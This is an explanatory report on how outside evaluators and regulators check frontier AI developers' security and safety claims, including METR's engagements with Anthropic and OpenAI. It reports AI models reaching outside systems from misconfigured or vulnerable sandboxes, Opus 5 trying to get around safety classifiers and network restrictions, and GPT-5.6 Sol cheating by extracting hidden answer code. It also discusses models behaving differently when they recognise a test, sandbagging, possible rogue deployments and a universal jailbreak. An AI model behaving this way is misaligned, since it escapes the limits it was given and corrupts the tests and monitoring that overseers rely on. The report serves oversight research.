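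The roadmap gives an idea of how far off SL5 is. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to find out how much such isolation would reduce productivity, but these lacked the physical security that would accompany it. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

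Anthropic's plans for research acceleration make this gap more urgent. In an earlier version of its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic expected that a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research would require security against theft by states. It has since declared its acceleration threshold crossed, about two months after a risk report that still treated state attackers as out of scope. The current policy is less definite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi explains that it recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but does not commit Anthropic to reaching it alone. He thinks Anthropic should probably at least be trying very hard to do what it thinks everyone should have to do.

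OpenAI has published less. Its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires additional security during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects will reach it, whether or not it releases them. The essay calls this an exception among safety policies because it explicitly covers internal models, but says that the details of what OpenAI would add and when are vague or missing.

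Google DeepMind makes the most direct use of RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level for each capability threshold: SL2 for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. These levels are easier to compare with other companies' policies than a list of controls would be. However, a recommended level is not evidence that Google's models have that protection.

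Most outside assessments are based on documents like these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security in 11 published policies, so the commitment is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 10% on one criterion, whether each risk threshold has a matching quantitative threshold for containment, because Anthropic offered only a vague estimate of the resources that should go into containment. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but a company's security could be better or worse than its policy suggests. To find out, an assessor would need access to the company's systems.

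### Test environments that nobody had tested

To secure a test environment, developers run models in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated so that the model shouldn't be able to reach anything outside it. The sandbox also helps protect the weights, since a model that could leave it might copy itself or help someone else do so. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it.

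In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic found different causes. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. In the three incidents that Anthropic then found in its own records, an outside testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, so the models reached outside systems without breaking out. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

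Anthropic had therefore assumed that its test environment was isolated. In its August post, it admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had reason to know that this was risky, because its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview said that its own sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured" in a way that would let an attacker as capable as the model escape. Anthropic was using the model to look for weaknesses in these sandboxes and thought it somewhat likely that the model would fail to break out, provided that it wasn't deliberately overlooking vulnerabilities. But this work covered only Anthropic's own sandboxes, and the July incidents happened in a partner's.

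Detection was also slow. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic's share prospectus describes four models that reached real systems in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Testing from inside the environment whether an outside address responded would have revealed the open connection before the first session. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

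In a test by AISI, the problem was instead that AISI had no reliable way to stop a run when a model went beyond its task. According to the blogger's account, the models took unauthorised action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so no check of the sandbox would have found a fault.

### What the companies now check

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its internal evaluations too, while it added further layers of protection. It now asks every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. The testers should also have the model try to escape, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should confirm that the task can be solved, because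 a model is more likely to look for a way around an impossible task. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope should end the exercise if the model goes outside it.

Anthropic has added a classifier to its own systems that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Layers of protection like this one work better together if they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time let through one attempt in a thousand if their failures are independent, but may let through one in ten if all three depend on the same configuration file.

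Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox tools to reach outside resources. This is limited evidence that the sandboxes are secure, since most of these models probably weren't trying to get out. The search also found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to an outside system being compromised. This finding is more useful because it shows that the errors were not confined to one careless partner.

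Deliberate escape tests, such as the ones OpenAI runs with teams of its strongest models, come closer to a measurement. But even a success rate of 0.1% per attempt would matter, because companies run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a higher rate would take about 3,000 attempts without a single escape. The result would apply only to the model and environment tested, so a stronger successor or a small change to the environment would require a new test.

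On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced another delay to its latest model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that training will start at least six weeks late, while a summary of Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release. If only the release were delayed, Anthropic would have a finished model to protect from theft in the meantime. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

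## What can outsiders check from published reports and from their own tests?

Most people outside an AI developer have only its published reports to rely on. They can't rerun the tests, but if a report has enough detail, they can check whether the results support the developer's conclusion. A few outside organisations, such as METR and AISI, also test some models, usually for a limited time and on terms that the developer sets.

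### What to look for in a system card

To judge a reported result, a reader needs to know:

- the version of the model, including which safeguards were on
- the tasks, preferably with an example, and how they relate to the danger in question
- the harness
- the budget of tokens, time and attempts
- the number of runs and how much their results varied
- the human baseline: who the people were, how long they had and what tools they used
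- the threshold, meaning the result that would have changed the company's decision

Without these details, a score can be misleading. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a different harness raised the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that all results come from the final snapshot of the model with its safeguards on, unless a section specifies otherwise. This tells readers which version a score belongs to, but they still have to check whether Anthropic turned the safeguards off for each capability test, because a low score with them on may partly reflect refusals. The introduction sets no similar default for the harness, the budget or the number of runs, so readers have to look for those in the later sections.

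The card quotes the definitions of CB-1 and CB-2, but the judgement on CB-2 is hard to check. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated chemistry and biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field, and that Opus 5 was therefore below the threshold. To check this, a reader has to assess both that evidence and the earlier decision on Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself had described as much less clear than its decisions on older models.

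Anthropic may also leave out expensive studies, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier. It may discuss a threshold in less detail if the matching protections are already in place. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a card can then contain little evidence about a model that would be dangerous without its protections.

A report that gives a percentage should also give the total, so that readers can work out how many cases there were. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. That would be fewer than 100 completions if Anthropic monitored a million, but could be nearly 100,000 if it monitored a billion.

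The threshold is often the hardest item to find. In one scenario from the biology tests of Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have met that threshold. If Anthropic never names one, each new model can score a little higher than the last, and no one will be able to point to the result that should have changed the decision.

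Readers can use a company's published numbers to dispute its conclusions. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that using the model internally did not make its research twice as fast. thezvi objects that the same card reports a 1.88-times acceleration in capability scores (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), and that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave an acceleration of 2 times or more.

thezvi is right that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling of the overall pace, but Anthropic's claim was about the part caused by AI. METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the increase in pace, or 0.7 of the 0.88 here. Without AI, the pace would then be about 1.18 times the old one, so the speed-up from AI is 1.88 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. By the same calculation, for AI's part to reach 2, the overall figure would have to reach about 2.7, which is above the published interval. The claim is therefore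 more defensible than thezvi allows, though it depends on an estimate of AI's share that readers can't check.

### Standards for reporting, and scores for the reports

Several groups have tried to standardise what developers report. The best-known standard for tests of dangerous abilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It started with chemical and biological tests, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. It covers most of the items on the list above, including the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the human baseline, and which results would rule the dangerous ability in or out. Reporting that last item would answer thezvi's question.

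The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies' openness more broadly. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from changes to the criteria. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The index covers topics such as training data and the effects of use as well as safety tests, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean that a company reports its capability tests badly.

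Outside evaluators' reports also have gaps. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

All of these methods measure disclosure, so a company could get full marks by filling in every line of a template for a test that misses the main danger. A good score is still useful because it means specialists have enough information to notice what the test misses.

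### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports but lets them decide most of the detail. Their summaries of risk assessments don't have to give the harness, budget or number of runs for each test, and a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

A developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety if published. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules give outsiders some assurance that a developer's published statements are accurate, but little that they are complete.

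California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risk from using their own models internally, but the regular summaries of their risk assessments go only to the state's emergency office.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, including on the risks of internal use. Large developers must publish a framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

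Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each model with systemic risk, they send the regulator, the EU's AI Office, a detailed report on their tests, their safeguards and their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

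Signatories to the code must consider risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a company's report on a model is due only when it puts the model on the EU market. By then its staff may have used the model for months, and a model it never releases may not need a report. None of the three sets of rules therefore guarantees that the public will learn about the strongest model inside a company.

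### Repeating a test, changing it, or bringing in other experts

Outsiders can also run tests themselves. If they repeat the developer's test, they can catch scoring mistakes, lucky runs and selective reporting, but repeating a badly chosen test reproduces its flaws. They also need the same version of the model, the same tasks and a similar harness, and developers often replace a version before anyone could repeat the work. OpenAI once gave METR a weaker substitute for repeating a test, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

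A different test can reveal that the developer chose the wrong tasks. For example, Anthropic's own cyber tests of Opus 5 included benchmarks such as ExploitBench, while AISI ran the model on its simulated networks. Agreement between two such tests is more convincing than a repeat of one test, because the same mistake is less likely to affect both. If they disagree, either could be flawed, or they could be measuring different skills.

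Outsiders may also have expertise that the company lacks, such as experience in attacking safeguards. For example, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that outside red-teaming it had organised confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

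AISI was unable to verify the final configuration properly. Blocking the known jailbreaks doesn't show how long it would take to find new ones, and AISI's first search had taken less than a working day. As Transformer points out, the lack of verification doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was dangerous to release, because the new safeguards may have worked and OpenAI also monitors accounts and bans suspicious users. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards worked. AISI could improve them by finding a weakness, but OpenAI had no obligation to wait for AISI to confirm the fix.

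### How deep the access goes

What outsiders can find depends heavily on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels by how much of the model an evaluator can see and change.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | False results it can help to expose |
|---|---|---|
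| None before release | Use the public product | Few, because refusals and usage limits can hide what the model can do |
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the written reasoning, a helpful-only version or the classifiers off | Failures caused by refusals or filters |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on chosen data, and see the probabilities of possible outputs and some internal activity | Failures caused by missing training, and rare successes that a small sample would miss |
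| White-box | Also read and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune towards any chosen objective | Hidden abilities, and good behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test |

Output probabilities reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. If a model picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the correct one at least once. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 1% directly. This works less well for long answers, because a model can phrase the same information in many ways, each with its own tiny probability.

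Evaluators also need information that they can't get from the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: the training data, how the company deploys the model, the company's internal test results, and the safeguards. If evaluators know which topics the developer removed from the training data, they can more easily interpret a failure on those topics. The training data can also help them spot a false success, where the model had already seen the answers. With full records of internal tests, they could discover that a developer had reported only the results with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

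Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels as an interpretation of the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for significant jumps in ability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

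Time is the third part of access. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

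A short testing window can also leave a gap in the published record. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take too long to develop, according to the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If a card includes no verdict from an outside evaluator, the evaluator may not have been able to reach one.

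Longer windows cause delay and also give the developer more time to keep training the model. If it does so during those 20 days, the evaluators' results may apply to a different version from the one released.

### METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days through an API, a connection that lets programs send it queries. That was half the time the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

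METR tested the model's capabilities with five tasks. One was a restricted version of the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The two tasks complement each other because a program can time a training run but can't easily check whether an argument is good.

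METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Tests like these help answer the first question because they show which kinds of research work the model can do. They help much less with the second, which depends on how fast Anthropic's research had been moving and why.

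In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Consistent findings are weaker than confirmation, and METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

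METR did not assess the model's alignment either, meaning whether it reliably behaves as its developer intends. A casual reader of the release announcement could easily miss this, because *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that METR and a second evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release, and discusses the results of Anthropic's own alignment audit in the next sentence.

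METR drafted the summary of its work, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The approval is good evidence that METR stood by the summary's contents, but readers can't tell from it what was in the draft or whether Anthropic changed anything.

Six weeks later, METR published the much longer assessment that put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace. The September finding is compatible with this estimate, because the estimate includes causes other than AI. But METR based the estimate on internal data and staff interviews, and had not expected a substantial acceleration before seeing them. Better tests of Opus 5.5 alone would probably not have led METR to the same conclusion.

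### When the outside test gives no clear answer

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with broader access. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to a risk questionnaire. Its access to the model was still black-box on Charnock and colleagues' scale, because METR could not fine-tune the model or inspect its internals.

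METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

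The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on how METR scored the cheating. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than the term "external evaluation" suggests.

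METR published all three figures and described how the model cheated. This gave readers a good reason to distrust any single time horizon for Sol, a reason they would not have seen if METR had published only one score.

METR did this evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. The two organizations informally understood that this review was to check for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

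METR also needs the companies' cooperation for future work. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models' weights.

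A developer could stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it disliked. These reports contain no evidence that METR softened its conclusions to avoid this, and its November assessment was unflattering. METR can also test any public model without permission, as Kinniment and colleagues did with recent models in November, but by then the developer alone has already made the release decision.

### Why developers limit access, and the replies

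Developers worry about leaks when they give evaluators access to their models. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model or study its classifiers learns how to get past its safeguards, and that information would help an attacker if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only version directly. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

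Companies can manage most of these risks without keeping evaluators out. A company can offer deeper access through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers, or let evaluators work on its premises. It can also set accounts to expire automatically, log everything an evaluator does, and require non-disclosure agreements. Other industries already use such measures for outside auditors. More advanced methods would let evaluators run computations without seeing the sensitive data, but they are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

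Non-disclosure agreements raise the same problem that METR had with Sol. An agreement that makes a company willing to share more can also let it block the evaluator's conclusions. A narrower agreement could protect technical details while guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish an overall judgement.

The other common objection is staff time. Someone has to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work, often while the company is busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and common standards, so that companies and evaluators don't have to negotiate every detail each time. One such standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the properties being tested. This would save some time, but a 20-day evaluation with deep access will still take more staff time than a one-week test through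 an API.

Apollo Research argues that black-box tests are no longer enough for dangers such as deception. Apollo and OpenAI got their evidence that recognising a test changed the o3 model's behaviour by editing the model's written reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. Anthropic likewise had to examine its models' internal activity to detect when they recognised a test without saying so.

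Apollo wants outside evaluators to have at least the model's raw written reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to use an equivalent method. More generally, they should have the same kinds of access that the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

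The demand for equal access is the strongest part of the proposal, because if a company needed to look inside a model to support a claim, an outsider can hardly check the claim without doing the same. The case for white-box access in every evaluation is weaker. Apollo's work centres on deception, where a model's outputs may be misleading, but testing whether a model can complete a network attack may need little more than a good harness, a large budget and disabled safeguards. Methods that look inside models are also unreliable, as the blind test of sandbagging detection showed, so deeper access would make finding a hidden ability more likely but not certain.

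Even full access to a model's internals would leave some questions open. In its evaluation of Sol, METR was reassured that OpenAI had found and shared incidents of overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse tendencies. But METR would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to evade the monitoring. To find out, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, including the monitoring, because testing a model before release can't settle the question.

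## What can outsiders check by working inside the company?

Evaluators need a company's own records to check whether its monitoring works, what its training rewarded, or why its research sped up, because no test of a finished model can show these things. Since 2025, a few evaluators have seen some of these records. METR began by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and later analysed the company's internal data for 11 weeks. In October 2026, six METR staff got desks in Anthropic's offices.

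### What the internal records add

Evaluators who can test unreleased models learn what the company's own staff are using, which may be months ahead of what customers have. They can also look at the raw results behind a published summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey. Readers of the summary couldn't recount the survey answers themselves.

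Training records show which behaviour the developer rewarded. If training penalised a model for cheating only when it mentioned the cheating in its written reasoning, the model might have learned to stop mentioning it rather than stop cheating. Its later good behaviour in tests would then be much less reassuring.

Employees can tell evaluators which records to ask for and describe problems that nobody wrote down. "They help you find your blind spots," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

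Collecting records to share with an outsider can expose a problem before the outsider reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, while collecting records for METR, the company came across a set that its search had missed. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

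Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents is a small sample. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that the search misses around half of them. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, and an outsider with the same records could use a different model or method.

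Outsiders have also attacked the companies' monitoring systems to see what gets past them. METR's *Updates* page describes two three-week exercises. A METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, with results published in March 2026. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's, with results published in October. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have run these tests through a public product, because the systems monitor agents that the companies use internally.

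### Four levels of assurance

An outside review can range from a quick read of a company's report to months of work with its raw data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a review deserves. The paper defines an audit as a third party using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards.

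At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. For example, they could conclude that the evidence they saw supports the company's claim about it. If the company left out a bad result, the auditors might never know. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models.

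At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. They can therefore draw some conclusions about how it handles risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

At AAL-3, auditors would take fewer of the company's claims for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out deception about anything significant. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even an excellent AAL-2 audit depends on some honesty from the company.

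The levels describe how well an auditor knows something, not how safe the company is. An auditor working at AAL-2 could conclude with high confidence that a company's security is terrible. An audit's findings can go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically once one of them no longer holds.

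Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could expect more work if audits became standard. But the proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and it would let an "auditor of auditors" revoke their accreditation.

### Six engagements with different terms

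METR has worked with non-public evidence from Anthropic under different terms, and once with such evidence from three other companies as well. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, so the terms differ mainly in time, access and publication.

| Engagement | Period or publication date | Access | Publication and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Published October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and further evidence in writing and in conversation | METR published a review that also covered the redactions |
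| Review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Published March 2026 | An unredacted report and other non-public evidence | METR published reviews of two versions and explained how they differed |
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026, published in May | Tests of internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR disclosed |
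| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report | Published October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and staff interviews | METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk; Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and did so heavily |
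| Embedded evaluators | Announced 15 October 2026 | Access to internal systems close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

In its sabotage reports, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR obtained more evidence by following up on the arguments in the 2025 drafts, which led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review. This probably gave the public a better report, but a reviewer who helps improve a document becomes less of an outsider to it, which is a reason to publish what changed. In March 2026, METR did something close to this by reviewing both the 11 February version and a revised one it received on 3 March.

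A review based only on a company's documents can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are right. For the March review, METR also had some evidence of its own, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from tests it had not released (METR, 2026).

Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review of the misalignment section but didn't use it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they made only minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and didn't change any conclusions, which is good evidence about this review. But if a company can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set, because readers don't see those it blocked. The three METR staff who wrote this review had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, and they expected different terms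 in future.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents used inside a company start operating outside its control, which METR calls a rogue deployment. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very robust.

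An evaluator who sees evidence from several companies can notice a problem they all share, which no single company could easily discover. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR stated that, except where noted in its report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore tell that they had most of what mattered, which they could not tell from the November assessment.

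### The November redactions and the October terms

METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic's research overlapped with the start of the embedded arrangement, but the two have different rules. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the assessment began well before the plan for embedded evaluators and is separate from it.

For the assessment, METR saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in different areas of training, and forecasts of future models' scores. This list comes from uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text. Anthropic had the right to redact any of this and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For example, thezvi notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing, so readers can't check METR's finding that nothing obvious would slow progress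 over the next year.

METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also conceded that the report doesn't achieve transparency about the evidence and that, as Infobae reports, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

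This is a serious weakness because the hidden evidence was open to interpretation. METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves unsure how to combine the evidence, so readers have to trust a judgement that other experts might have disputed. If Anthropic had redacted only a single decisive number, readers would just have to trust that METR had read it correctly.

The embedded evaluators work under narrower redaction rules. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says that the six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with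 them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

The two accounts differ slightly on the limits. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. UA.News lists the same three as examples of what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR can base its judgement on information that it sees but isn't allowed to publish.

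It's also unclear whether the October terms would have prevented the November redactions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. Some of that information might count as model architecture, but data on how much AI speeds up research probably wouldn't. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be better evidence of how the terms work in practice than their wording is.

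### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier.

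SecureBio, the non-profit that tested Astra's refusals of biology requests, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Outside expertise in biology is useful here because Anthropic's CB-2 decisions depend heavily on expert judgement. But SecureBio needs approval to publish, so if no review appears, the public won't know whether SecureBio is still working on it or Anthropic has refused permission.

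Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. Starting small with a new partner makes sense, but it gives SecureBio a reason not to upset Anthropic in the review that Anthropic will weigh when it decides. Any evaluator who hopes to move up a tier has the same incentive.

Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

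### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
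| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Covers one training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
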